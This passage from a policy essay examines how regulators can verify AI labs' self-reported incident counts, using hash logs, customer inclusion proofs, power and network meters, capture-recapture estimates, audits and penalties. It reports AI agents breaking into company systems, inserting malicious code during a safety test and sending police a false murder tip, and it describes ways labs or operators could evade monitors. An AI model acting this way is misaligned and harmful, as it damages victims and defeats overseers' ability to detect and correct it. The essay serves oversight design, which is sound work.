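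Proposals for AI arms-control agreements rely on the same principle. In *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, the verifier holds only hashes of a data centre's network traffic, while the operator keeps the traffic. The verifier can later pick a random sample, which the operator must load into a secure machine on the operator's premises. The machine releases only findings that both sides have agreed to disclose. MIRI's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes a related design that also samples from records fixed in advance, to keep the cost low. Old records can be rechecked with better software, so a lab that disguises an incident also has to fool classifiers that don't exist yet. Researchers have tried sealed records for nuclear weapons too. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) describes a system in which each country keeps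 its own data and uses a 384-byte proof to show that it complies with a treaty.

All of this depends on Lab C keeping the records. A hash of a deleted conversation shows that an entry existed, but nobody can recover the conversation from it. Labs have legitimate reasons not to keep everything, such as users' deletion requests and business contracts that forbid storage. The regulator could let labs delete such content if they keep the reviewers' decision and log the reason for the deletion. It would also have to set a retention period for everything else, or Lab C could answer any later demand by saying it no longer has the file.

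## Checking the number against records the lab does not control

Lab C can leave a break-in out of its own log, but it can't remove it from the hospital's server records. A regulator can compare those records, customers' invoices or cloud providers' bills with what Lab C reported. Cryptocurrency exchanges already use a low-effort check of this kind, in which customers verify that the reported total includes their own balances.

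### Letting people look for their own entry

A cryptocurrency exchange in financial trouble is tempted to understate what it owes its customers, much as Lab C is tempted to understate its incidents. In 2014, the year the large exchange Mt. Gox went bankrupt, Gregory Maxwell proposed a "proof of liabilities" to expose such understatement. *Distributed Auditing Proofs of Liabilities* (Chalkias, Lewi and colleagues, 2020) describes a corrected version and suggests using it for other numbers that an organisation would want to understate, such as complaints about offensive posts or a country's virus cases. Binance, Kraken and OKX now publish proofs of this general kind, according to *Mitigating Collusion in Proofs of Liabilities* (Mohamed and Karame, 2026).

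The proof is a hash tree like the one for Lab C's log, except that every node also holds a number. Suppose Lab C has four business customers, with 40, 25, 10 and 5 conversations. It joins the entries in pairs to make nodes of 65 and 15, then joins those into a top node of 80, the total it reports. The third customer can check its own 10 using only the neighbouring entry of 5 and the other pair's node of 65. It recalculates the top node and compares it with the published one. If Lab C had left this customer out, the lab couldn't supply numbers and hashes that lead to the published node.

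In Maxwell's original version, each node's hash covered only the sum of the two numbers below it, so Lab C could give the first pair a total of 40 instead of 65. It would tell the first customer that its neighbour had 0 conversations and the second that its neighbour had 15, and both would calculate 40. Hashing the two numbers separately prevents this. To keep customers from seeing each other's figures, Chalkias and colleagues replace the numbers with commitments that can still be added together. They also require range proofs, because otherwise Lab C could invent a customer with minus 30 conversations.

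If Lab C leaves out *t* entries, and each owner independently checks with probability *c*, the chance that at least one of them notices is

1 − (1 − *c*)^*t*.

Suppose Lab C omits 20 incidents and each affected company has a 5% chance of checking. The chance that at least one notices is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. That falls to 18% if each company's chance of checking is 1%, and rises to 99% if it is 20%.

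Gaps in usage figures are easier to find. If Lab C leaves out 1% of its conversations, 300 checks on randomly chosen conversations will find at least one omission with 95% probability, whether the lab handled a million conversations or 1.5 billion. Random checks are impractical for rare incidents. If 20 incidents were missing among 1.5 billion conversations, finding one with 95% probability would take about 225 million checks. Only the companies that suffered the incidents can realistically find the gap.

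### Why the real odds are worse

Kim, Bator and colleagues (2026), in *LPOR*, assume that at most 0.1% of an exchange's customers run the usual cryptographic check. At that rate, an exchange that left out 100 customers would have less than a 10% chance of being caught. They propose a simpler check and calculate that the chance would rise to 63% if 1% of customers used it and to 99% if 5% did. They assumed these participation rates and did not test them on real customers.

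The formula also assumes that the lab doesn't know who will check. If customers have to ask the lab for their proofs, the lab learns which ones never ask and can leave them out next time. Chalkias and colleagues recommend private information retrieval, a technique that lets someone fetch a record without revealing which one. Even then, Lab C could guess that a small clinic without security staff is less likely to check than a bank.

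Mohamed and Karame point out that customers may also collude. In their example, an exchange records a customer's balance as zero, and she keeps quiet in return for getting her money before everyone else. For Lab C, the equivalent would be a confidential settlement with a hospital. Mohamed and Karame propose requiring the customer's signature on every change to an entry and letting auditors check all the signatures. Business customers could sign their usage figures in this way. It wouldn't work for incidents, because Lab C would be unlikely to ask a hospital to sign for a break-in it was trying to hide.

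A person who finds an entry missing also needs evidence, because otherwise nobody can tell a real omission from a false complaint. Chalkias and colleagues suggest sending signed receipts to the user's email or phone, where the company can't delete them. A lab could easily issue one for each conversation. But it issues no receipt for a break-in, so the hospital would have to rely on its own server logs and show that the intruder was Lab C's model.

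Inclusion checks catch undercounting but not overcounting, because an invented entry has no real user to report it. Chalkias and colleagues accept this limit because they designed the scheme for organisations with no reason to overstate the number. That assumption is fair for incidents, but a lab could overstate conversations to lower its incident rate. If Lab C had 31 incidents in 1.5 billion conversations but reported 3 billion conversations, its rate would fall from 20.7 per billion to 10.3, and every real user would still find their entry.

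The checks fail completely when nobody outside the lab knows about the incident. If a model gets into a company's system and the company never notices, it has no reason to look for an entry. If a model misbehaves only inside the lab, there is no outside company to look for one.

### Counting use from outside

Business customers have a financial reason to count their own use, because labs usually charge them by the token, a piece of text that is often part of a word. *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (2026) describes an audit that matches each request the provider accepted with exactly one settled receipt and then recalculates the bill. A regulator could ask Lab C's largest customers, and the cloud companies that resell its models, for their own totals and compare them with Lab C's entries. Payment records would also help detect overcounting, since invented conversations bring in no money, but they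 would not cover people who use a free chatbot.

Requests are a better unit than tokens for this check because customers send the requests and can count them. Token counts are harder to verify, since models often produce hidden reasoning that customers pay for but can't see. Hoque, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Token Inflation*, studied three recent methods for auditing token counts and found that a dishonest provider could greatly overstate the counts without detection. They conclude that the counts must depend on evidence outside the provider's control. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) reports better results with a statistical test, which caught a misreporting provider after at most about 70 outputs while keeping the chance of a false accusation below 5%. The experiment used several misreporting methods from earlier research, so it doesn't show how well the test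 would work against a provider that knew about it.

The regulator can also make its own records. *IMMACULATE* (2026) proposes that an auditor send a provider a small number of queries that look like ordinary requests, then require proof that the provider ran them as promised. A regulator could use the same method to check Lab C's usage figure, by holding 300 conversations through ordinary accounts and later looking for them in Lab C's tree. It then wouldn't have to rely on users to check. This would probably catch Lab C if it had left out 1% of conversations at random, but not if it had left out one big customer's traffic, which the regulator's accounts can't imitate.

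*IMMACULATE* relies on the argument that a provider gains from cheating on bills only if it cheats on a substantial share of requests. That argument doesn't hold for incident counts, because Lab C can make its record look much better by hiding 20 conversations out of 1.5 billion.

### Meters on chips and cables

Researchers who want to verify international AI agreements have proposed measuring the hardware. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200, a chip for AI data centres. They recorded how its current changed while it trained models, ran them to answer requests, or did unrelated work. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish the three with 97% accuracy, even for models it had not seen before. The chip can report its own power use, but the operator controls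 the software that reads it and could replay old readings. An auditor's probe avoids this risk, but someone has to install and guard it.

Gargiulo and Kulp also tried four ways of disguising training as ordinary use. They tested each disguise against a classifier that had learned from the other three. The classifier caught at least 99% of the training under three of the disguises. Under the fourth it caught between 48% and 88%, depending on the model, and an extra rule raised this to at least 98%.

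Kimpson (2026) took the opposite approach in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, building a monitor from recordings of permitted work alone. The monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary requests, with a median delay of 3 seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of permitted work. However, the experiment used one chip and a very small model. An operator could also defeat the monitor by secretly training a model during the initial recordings. The monitor would then miss hidden training without raising any alarm on permitted work.

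A regulator could use such probes to estimate how long Lab C's chips spent answering requests. Combined with the chips' maximum speed, that estimate would give an upper limit on usage and might show that a claim of 3 billion conversations is too high. It wouldn't give a useful lower limit, because one long agent task can use as much computing as many short questions. A probe also can't show what a conversation was about, because the current looks much the same whether a model is writing a recipe or breaking into a hospital's network.

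Network meters would come closer to the content. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that would sit on every cable between a data centre and the outside world. As in the arms-control proposals, the verifier would hold only hashes of the traffic and could demand the data later. Unlike Lab C's hourly roots, which cover only what Lab C chose to log, these hashes would cover everything that passed through the cable. If an operator misreported 0.1% of its records, 3,200 random challenges would have a 96% chance of exposing it.

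Cankaya and colleagues have not yet tested the design on real hardware, and it works only if the data centre has no other connection to the outside. It would be most useful when a victim knows the hour of a break-in, because the regulator could then demand the traffic from that hour. Someone would still have to decide whether that traffic amounted to an incident. For break-ins that nobody has noticed, random challenges are no better than random checks by users.

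### How the incidents of 2026 came to light

GovAI observed in September that, despite the reporting laws already in force, the public had learned of the recent incidents only from independent researchers, AI companies' own announcements, companies that AI agents had broken into, and government evaluators. In one of these incidents, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

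Anthropic itself discovered that its model had sent the Philadelphia police a false murder tip, but the police criticised the company for taking two months to report it (The Straits Times, *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police*, 2026). The police already had the tip but had marked it as spam and not investigated it (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, 2026). Hoefer notes that Anthropic also reported the visa applications to the government itself.

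The police and the State Department both held evidence that Anthropic couldn't have deleted. As far as the published accounts show, neither knew that an AI model had produced it. So an outside record is of little use until someone connects it to a model. GovAI recommends requiring more reliable ways to attribute actions to agents, which would help people in the Philadelphia police's position.

Matias and Zhang (2026) report in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other companies that nobody had previously discovered or disclosed. The labs' earlier counts would have left these incidents out. Such counts depend on how hard labs look, so a total that doubled after a search like this would not mean that the models had become twice as dangerous. Matias and Zhang add that developers can't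 easily observe incidents involving open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. For those, the regulator would need reports from the businesses that deploy the models.

Public incident databases are another outside source, but their counts are unreliable. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 recorded incidents with companies' own risk disclosures, warns that such databases depend on media coverage. They miss incidents that nobody reported and overrepresent large companies in the English-speaking world. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) got its largest block of entries from a single research site, and it warns that none of its counts can show how often incidents occur. A regulator can still use these databases to look for specific incidents that a lab has left out of its figures.

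### Estimating what both lists missed

Comparing two incomplete lists of incidents can give a rough estimate of how many are on neither. Biologists developed the method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) uses a version of it to estimate deaths that no reporting system recorded.

Suppose Lab C found 11 incidents, and companies independently reported 17 break-ins by its model to the regulator. Six incidents appear on both lists.

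| | Companies reported it | Companies did not report it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab C found it | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| Lab C did not find it | 11 | Unknown | |
| Total | 17 | | |

The companies reported 6 of Lab C's 11 incidents, or about 55%. If they also reported 55% of all the incidents, their 17 reports imply a total of about 31. The general formula is

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*,

where *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the lists and *m* is the number of incidents on both. Here that gives 11 × 17 / 6, or about 31. The two lists together contain 22 different incidents, so about nine are on neither.

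The estimate is rough because there are so few incidents. A common correction for small numbers lowers it to about 30, with a 95% range of roughly 19 to 41, although the lists already show at least 22 incidents. The regulator can still conclude that Lab C's figure of 11 is far too low.

The calculation depends on three assumptions:

- **The lists match correctly.** If Lab C recorded two of the shared break-ins under a different address, the regulator would find only four matches and estimate 47 incidents. Public databases make matching harder. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that two of the best-known ones define incidents slightly differently, and that one of them can split a single incident across several entries.
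- **Being on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to be on the other.** If a break-in crashes a server, both the company and Lab C will probably notice. Had nine incidents been on both lists for this reason, the estimate would be 21, well below the true 31.
- **Every incident could have reached either list.** The method can't count misbehaviour inside the lab that no outside company had any chance of seeing.

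If these assumptions hold, it doesn't matter whether Lab C missed the other 20 incidents or hid them. But a lab that was careful about hiding incidents would report only those that outsiders already knew about. If all 11 of Lab C's incidents were also on the companies' list, the estimate would be 17, and the companies' list would seem complete. The regulator can make this harder by having Lab C commit to its list before it learns what the companies reported, though Lab C would still know about any incident that a company had complained about to it directly.

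This method requires the regulator to match individual incidents, which a secure sum can't do. Private set intersection, another form of secure computation, can count the entries two lists share without revealing them. Both lists would need to describe each break-in identically, for example by the system's address and the date.

Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, tested capture-recapture on AI agents by replaying recorded sessions while repeatedly crashing the software that carried the logs. The estimate used three incomplete records: the agents' own logs, the receiving servers' access logs, and a record of what had changed on the system by the end. A separate ledger kept the true count. The estimate's 95% range contained that count in 269 of 277 runs. Theodoro had planned 300 runs but excluded 23 because of problems with their data. If those count as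 failures, the success rate is just under 90%, and the experiment no longer shows that the method meets its 90% target.

The estimates depended heavily on the third record. Without it, the range contained the true count in only 10 of the 277 runs. The crashes hit both sets of logs at once, so the logs tended to miss the same actions. In separate simulations, matching actions by what they did rather than by an exact identifier cut the success rate in one environment from about 95% to 40%, and nothing in the estimates showed that they were wrong.

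A regulator should be wary of pairing Lab C's log with its cloud provider's log of the same traffic, because one fault could affect both. A better second list would be the changes that the affected companies find on their own systems.

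## Audits and penalties for false reports

Companies that notice a break-in can show that Lab C's count is too low. But if no company notices, somebody has to search the lab's own files. An auditor could do this if the auditor knows where to look and doesn't depend on Lab C for its next contract.

### What an auditor has to see

To find incidents that Lab C left out of its count, an auditor has to start from material that Lab C didn't use for the count and check whether the incidents in it are among the 11 that Lab C reported. Looking up each of the 11 in the log and checking that it meets the definition would catch invented or duplicated incidents but not omissions, and Lab C has no reason to invent any.

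That takes far more access. The auditor needs the reviewers' decisions, including any they reversed, and the classifier's scores for all conversations, not just the flagged ones. A record of every change to the threshold would show whether Lab C had raised it halfway through the quarter. The auditor must also be able to read the conversations, preferably on the lab's premises and under a duty of secrecy to its users. Lab C can open its committed count to the auditor, who can then confirm it without telling the regulator the number.

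### Why a random sample finds nothing

If *K* of a lab's *N* conversations contain an incident, a random sample of *n* conversations will contain, on average,

*n* × *K* / *N*

incidents. For a million of Lab C's 1.5 billion conversations, that is 1,000,000 × 31 / 1,500,000,000, or about 0.02. The auditor would need to draw nearly 50 such samples to expect a single incident, and it might be one that Lab C had already reported.

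Even if Lab C had 4,500 incidents, a sample of a million conversations would include none of them about 5% of the time. A 95% chance of including at least one of the 31 would require a sample of about 138 million conversations. Reading them at two minutes each would take roughly 9,200 people a full quarter.

The auditor should instead search places where incidents are much more common. Suppose that Lab C's 20 missing incidents are distributed like this, with each item counted only once:

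| Where the auditor looks | Items | Missing incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations that scored just below the classifier's threshold | 50,000 | 8 |
| Agent tasks from accounts that Lab C later banned | 10,000 | 4 |
| Support tickets and complaints | 2,000 | 3 |
| Threads in the staff's internal incident channels | 500 | 2 |
| Everything else | About 1.5 billion | 3 |

Lab C might have banned an account for hacking without asking whether the model had gone further than the user wanted. A customer might have complained that an agent logged in somewhere it shouldn't have, and support might have treated the complaint as a billing dispute. Engineers often discuss a strange event among themselves before anyone decides what to call it.

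One person could read all the tickets and threads in about two weeks. Another could spend the quarter reading 15,000 of the conversations just below the threshold and would have a 94% chance of finding at least one of the eight incidents there. One unreported incident would show that the reported count of 11 is wrong. In a quarter, four people could read everything in the first four rows and, if they made no mistakes, find 17 of the 20 incidents.

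They would still miss the three in the last row, so this kind of search can prove that a count is too low but not that it is complete. Lab C could also learn which places auditors search and tell its engineers to stop using the incident channels. The auditor should therefore choose where to look after Lab C has committed to its figure, and vary the choice from year to year.

### Planted incidents

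The auditor can plant artificial incidents to estimate how many real ones Lab C's process misses. The five labs count only break-ins that a model carries out without instruction, so the auditor can't order a model to produce one. The auditor would have to write realistic logs, perhaps by altering real cases from earlier quarters. A few Lab C engineers would then add the logs to the classifier's queue without telling the reviewers.

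Suppose the auditor plants 100 incidents and the reviewers confirm 35. If Lab C also catches 35% of its real incidents, its count of 11 implies a total of 11 / 0.35, or about 31. With 100 planted cases, the true detection rate could plausibly be from 26% to 45%, so the total could be between about 24 and 42. If the planted cases are easier to spot than real ones, the estimate will be too low.

Planted cases measure how well a lab detects incidents, but not whether it reports them honestly. If Lab C's reviewers confirm 95 of the 100 planted cases, the same calculation turns a report of 11 into an estimate of 12, even if managers have dropped 20 confirmed incidents from the count. The auditor would find the dropped incidents by comparing the submitted number with the reviewers' decisions in the log.

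### What Danish taxpayers left out

Tax authorities have long relied on figures that people report about themselves. Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues (2011), in *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?*, analysed an experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers. Officials thoroughly audited a random half and did not audit the rest. The following year, they sent letters threatening an audit to randomly chosen people in both groups.

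NBER's *Evidence from a Tax Audit Experiment in Denmark* found that people hid almost none of the income that someone else, such as an employer or a bank, also reported to the authorities. An earlier version, *Unwilling or unable to cheat?*, puts the evasion rate at 0.3% for this income and 37% for income that only the taxpayer reported. Third parties reported 95% of all income, so the overall rate was only about 2%. The NBER paper attributes the low rate more to the difficulty of cheating than to moral reluctance. Audits and threatening letters made people declare more of the income that only they could report.

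When a hospital has reported a break-in to the regulator, Lab C knows the regulator can check its own report, much as a tax office can check a salary. The regulator has no such check on break-ins that only Lab C could have seen, which are more like a plumber's cash earnings. The experiment suggests that a lab would report the first kind fairly honestly and leave out many of the second. Reports from affected companies are therefore valuable even if few come in, provided that labs can't predict which incidents those companies will report.

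California's SB 53 lets members of the public, as well as developers, report critical safety incidents, but public reporting is underused. The Office of Emergency Services only has to review the developers' reports.

The 37% figure shouldn't be applied to labs, because a plumber can hide income without anyone's help, while a lab would need many employees to stay silent. Plumbers also know what they earned, but a lab may not know about all its incidents. The threat of an audit might make Lab C report incidents it was hiding, but it would lead to reports of incidents the lab hadn't found only if it also made the lab search harder.

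### Who pays the auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat used to let industrial plants choose and pay the private auditors who measured their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a new system in a two-year trial, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. According to 3ie, which supports evaluations of development programmes, it was the first randomised trial of an environmental regulation. Of the 473 plants in the trial, 233 moved to the new system and the rest continued as before.

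The new system assigned each plant an auditor at random and paid the auditor a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent agencies repeated a random sample of the measurements. In the second year, auditors also earned a bonus for accuracy.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Repeat measurements put the true share at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Auditors in the new system were 80% less likely to report that a plant met the limit when it did not, and the plants then reduced their pollution.

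Illinois will be the first US state to face this problem with AI labs, through its yearly outside audits. NYU Stern's *Show Your Work* (2026) explains that the auditors will check whether labs follow their own safety frameworks. New York dropped a similar requirement after months of negotiation in which the industry had a lot of influence. Checking whether a lab follows its framework is easier than checking a count. Lab C could perfectly follow its written procedure for finding incidents and still miss 20 because the procedure was poor.

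If Lab C can choose and pay its own auditor, a regulator should expect flattering results. A central pool and random assignment would be easy to copy, although five labs and perhaps a handful of qualified firms would allow far fewer pairings than in Gujarat. A second auditor could also repeat the check by reading the same logs, but this works only if the logs are complete, whereas an inspector in Gujarat could go back to the chimney and measure the smoke again. The plants received several reforms at once, so a regulator can't tell from the trial which one it could safely leave out.

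### Facebook's missing users

Privacy protection can't fix incomplete data. Facebook gave researchers a huge data set on how people used links on its platform, adding random noise to protect individual users. In September 2021 it admitted that the US figures left out people with no detectable political leaning, about half of its American users. The Italian researcher Fabio Giglietto had found the problem by comparing the data with a separate report that Facebook had published, Davey Alba reported in The New York Times. Facebook blamed a technical error and apologised.

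Researchers knew how much error the noise added and could allow for it, but that calculation didn't cover people who were missing before Facebook added the noise. Similarly, if the five labs add enough noise to hide any one person, their false total of 34 will come with a margin of about 3 either way. The true figure was 54, but a reader might reasonably conclude that it was between 31 and 37.

This case applies directly to labs because it involved a large technology company and a privacy-protected data set. It also shows that a count can be incomplete without anyone lying. Giglietto could compare two published figures, but a regulator that receives only a secure total might have nothing to compare it with. That is a good reason to ask labs how many conversations they scanned.

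### What a false report costs

| Law | Maximum penalty | Main grounds | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | $1 million per violation | Not reporting a critical safety incident; a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | State attorney general |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | The same | State attorney general |
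| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Breaking the Act's rules; giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information when the Commission asks for it | European Commission |

The state penalties apply only to developers with revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) sets no fine for those that don't. An analysis by the California Legislature lists a late cut in the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and a new exemption for false statements made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances.

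A fine deters a lab only if it exceeds the gain from lying divided by the chance of getting caught. If Lab C would lose $20 million in contracts if people knew about its 31 incidents, and it has a 10% chance of getting caught, the fine would have to exceed $200 million. California's maximum for one false statement is far too small. *Article 101* of the EU rules would allow the European Commission to fine a lab with €10 billion in turnover up to €300 million. Better audits would help as much as bigger fines. If the chance of detection rose to 94%, a fine of about $21 million would be enough.

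Lab C's false count of 11 may not break California's law. Most of its break-ins would fall short of a critical safety incident, so it had no duty to report them individually. The state would have to argue that a quarterly count of break-ins is a statement about catastrophic risk or how the lab manages it. It could do so because the law's definition of catastrophic risk includes large cyberattacks by unsupervised models. But a regulator that wants reliable counts should seek a law that requires the count and penalises a false one. New York may not need a new law, because the New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act lets the responsible office consider additional reporting requirements.

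The laws also differ on incidents that a lab failed to find. California's deadline runs from the discovery of an incident, so it never starts for a lab that never looks. New York's can run from a reasonable belief that an incident occurred, which makes it harder for a lab to avoid the duty by not drawing the obvious conclusion. The EU can fine labs for negligent breaches as well as intentional ones, which is probably the best basis for penalising a lab that barely searched.

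Enforcement in the EU has only just begun. Fischer and Presta (2026) report in *AI Goes Off Script* that the Commission's AI Office judged OpenAI's disclosure about the Hugging Face break-in insufficient and opened an investigation. They doubt that OpenAI had to report the break-in. Bastians and Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, consider it reportable but warn that future incidents may not be.

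ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) argues that without outside verification, California will enforce SB 53 only in fairly egregious cases. The advocacy group adds that the law sets no minimum standard for a lab's own safety commitments. A lab can therefore reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less.

### Employees who know the real number

If Lab C's managers cut its figure from 31 to 11, some of its reviewers would know. SB 53 protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report to the attorney general, a federal authority or a suitable manager if they have reasonable cause to believe that the lab has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an internal channel for anonymous reports,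 give monthly updates on each investigation and inform directors every quarter.

An employee who sues over retaliation has to show that speaking up contributed to it. The lab must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same thing anyway. This protection is strong, but Winshell (2025) reports in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed who qualifies. The legislature removed contractors altogether. If Lab C hires an outside firm to review its flagged conversations, the people who see the most incidents may have no protection under this law.

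An employee reporting Lab C's false count would also have to believe that the lab broke the law, which is doubtful for the reasons above. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section. In the EU, the general whistleblower directive covers breaches of the AI Act and protects contractors as well as employees.

From January 2027, California's attorney general must publish a yearly summary of reports from covered employees. A regulator could compare this summary with the labs' own figures. If the labs reported no incidents in a year when employees made a dozen complaints, the regulator would have a reason to send in an auditor.

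### Records that labs may delete

An auditor can do little if Lab C has deleted the conversations. LaRoche (2026), in *The Forensic Gap in AI Safety Laws*, points out that the state laws require incident reports but do not specify what investigation must follow or what evidence a lab must keep. The retention rule in SB 53 and the RAISE Act applies only when a lab redacts a document before publishing it, and requires the lab to keep the full version for five years.

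GovAI's proposal for a list of data that labs must preserve would close this gap. For an incident count, the list should include agents' action logs, classifier scores, threshold changes and reviewers' decisions. A year seems the shortest retention period a regulator could accept, since Anthropic disclosed its model's first visa application about five months after the model sent it. Full conversations are harder to preserve because of users' privacy, but a lab could keep the conversations that fall in the groups an auditor is likely to search and delete most of the rest.

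### Near misses and independent investigations

GovAI's September 2026 brief recommends reports of near misses and independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) also counts near misses as incidents. In California, a duty to report near misses would partly reverse a late change to SB 53 that limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm. Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the law, now says it was a mistake that it didn't cover the OpenAI hack, according to Pho's *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (2026).

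Near misses are common enough for auditors to test a lab's detection on real cases, but they are more ambiguous than incidents of actual harm. Two honest labs might disagree widely about which events could have caused harm, so the total number of near misses would partly reflect how cautious their reviewers are.

OpenAI allowed an outside investigation after the Hugging Face break-in, but GovAI says the limited scope of such voluntary investigations left important questions unanswered. An investigator with legal powers could decide which months to examine, instead of accepting the period the lab offers.

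In *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a bargain in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while government bodies verify the companies' claims. They want California to build its capacity for outside assessment and make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. They also see how to sort incoming reports as an important early decision, which it would be if near misses multiplied the number of reports.

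### The dispute over safe harbours

GovAI suggests piloting safe harbours, which would protect labs from some legal consequences if they report early and candidly. IAPS's *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* gives the basic reason for them, which is that developers are reluctant to disclose information that could increase their legal exposure. A heavy fine for each incident might have an even worse effect, because Lab C could avoid the fines by not looking for incidents.

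Supporters of a safe harbour can also point to aviation, where NASA has collected confidential safety reports from American pilots and others since 1976. Pilots who report an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty, though accidents and crimes don't qualify. The programme has produced a great many reports, but NASA warns that they can't be used to measure how often a problem occurs, because reporting is voluntary. Even a successful safe harbour may therefore not give a regulator a reliable count.

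Critics can answer that labs have had little to fear so far and still haven't been very candid. Fischer and Presta report that OpenAI waited a month to tell Australia that an agent had breached its Medicare statistics portal, then emailed a general public inbox. Google waited almost two months to tell the public that Gemini had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and only did so when a newspaper asked. OpenAI apologised and said it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation. This suggests that OpenAI delayed out of caution rather than fear of a fine, and a safe harbour with a short deadline might have helped.

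A more serious objection is that a safe harbour could reward poor detection. Lab C would be protected for the 11 incidents it found and pay nothing for the 20 it missed. Supporters can reply that the protection should cover only reported incidents. Lab C would then face the full penalty if a hospital later revealed one of the other 20, so it would have a reason to find that incident first. The threat of a penalty works for break-ins that outsiders might notice, but it gives Lab C no reason to look for misbehaviour that would otherwise remain unknown outside the lab.

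Penalising false figures and poor searches for incidents, but not high counts, seems to be the best compromise. A lab would qualify for the safe harbour only if it caught a minimum share of planted incidents, kept the required records and let an auditor choose what to read. It would lose the protection if it knowingly submitted a false number. The safe harbour shouldn't stop a hospital from suing over its own losses, though the law might prevent the hospital from using the lab's report as evidence.

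IAPS also proposes something like a bond, which developers would pay before joining a reporting scheme and get back in stages if they took part in good faith. This would penalize bad reporting financially without charging developers for each incident they admit. Someone would still have to judge good faith, and a developer's results on planted incidents would test it more objectively than the number of reports it files.

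A pilot would need the same test. If reported incidents rose after a safe harbour began, and the labs also caught a larger share of planted incidents, the regulator would know that better detection caused at least some of the increase.
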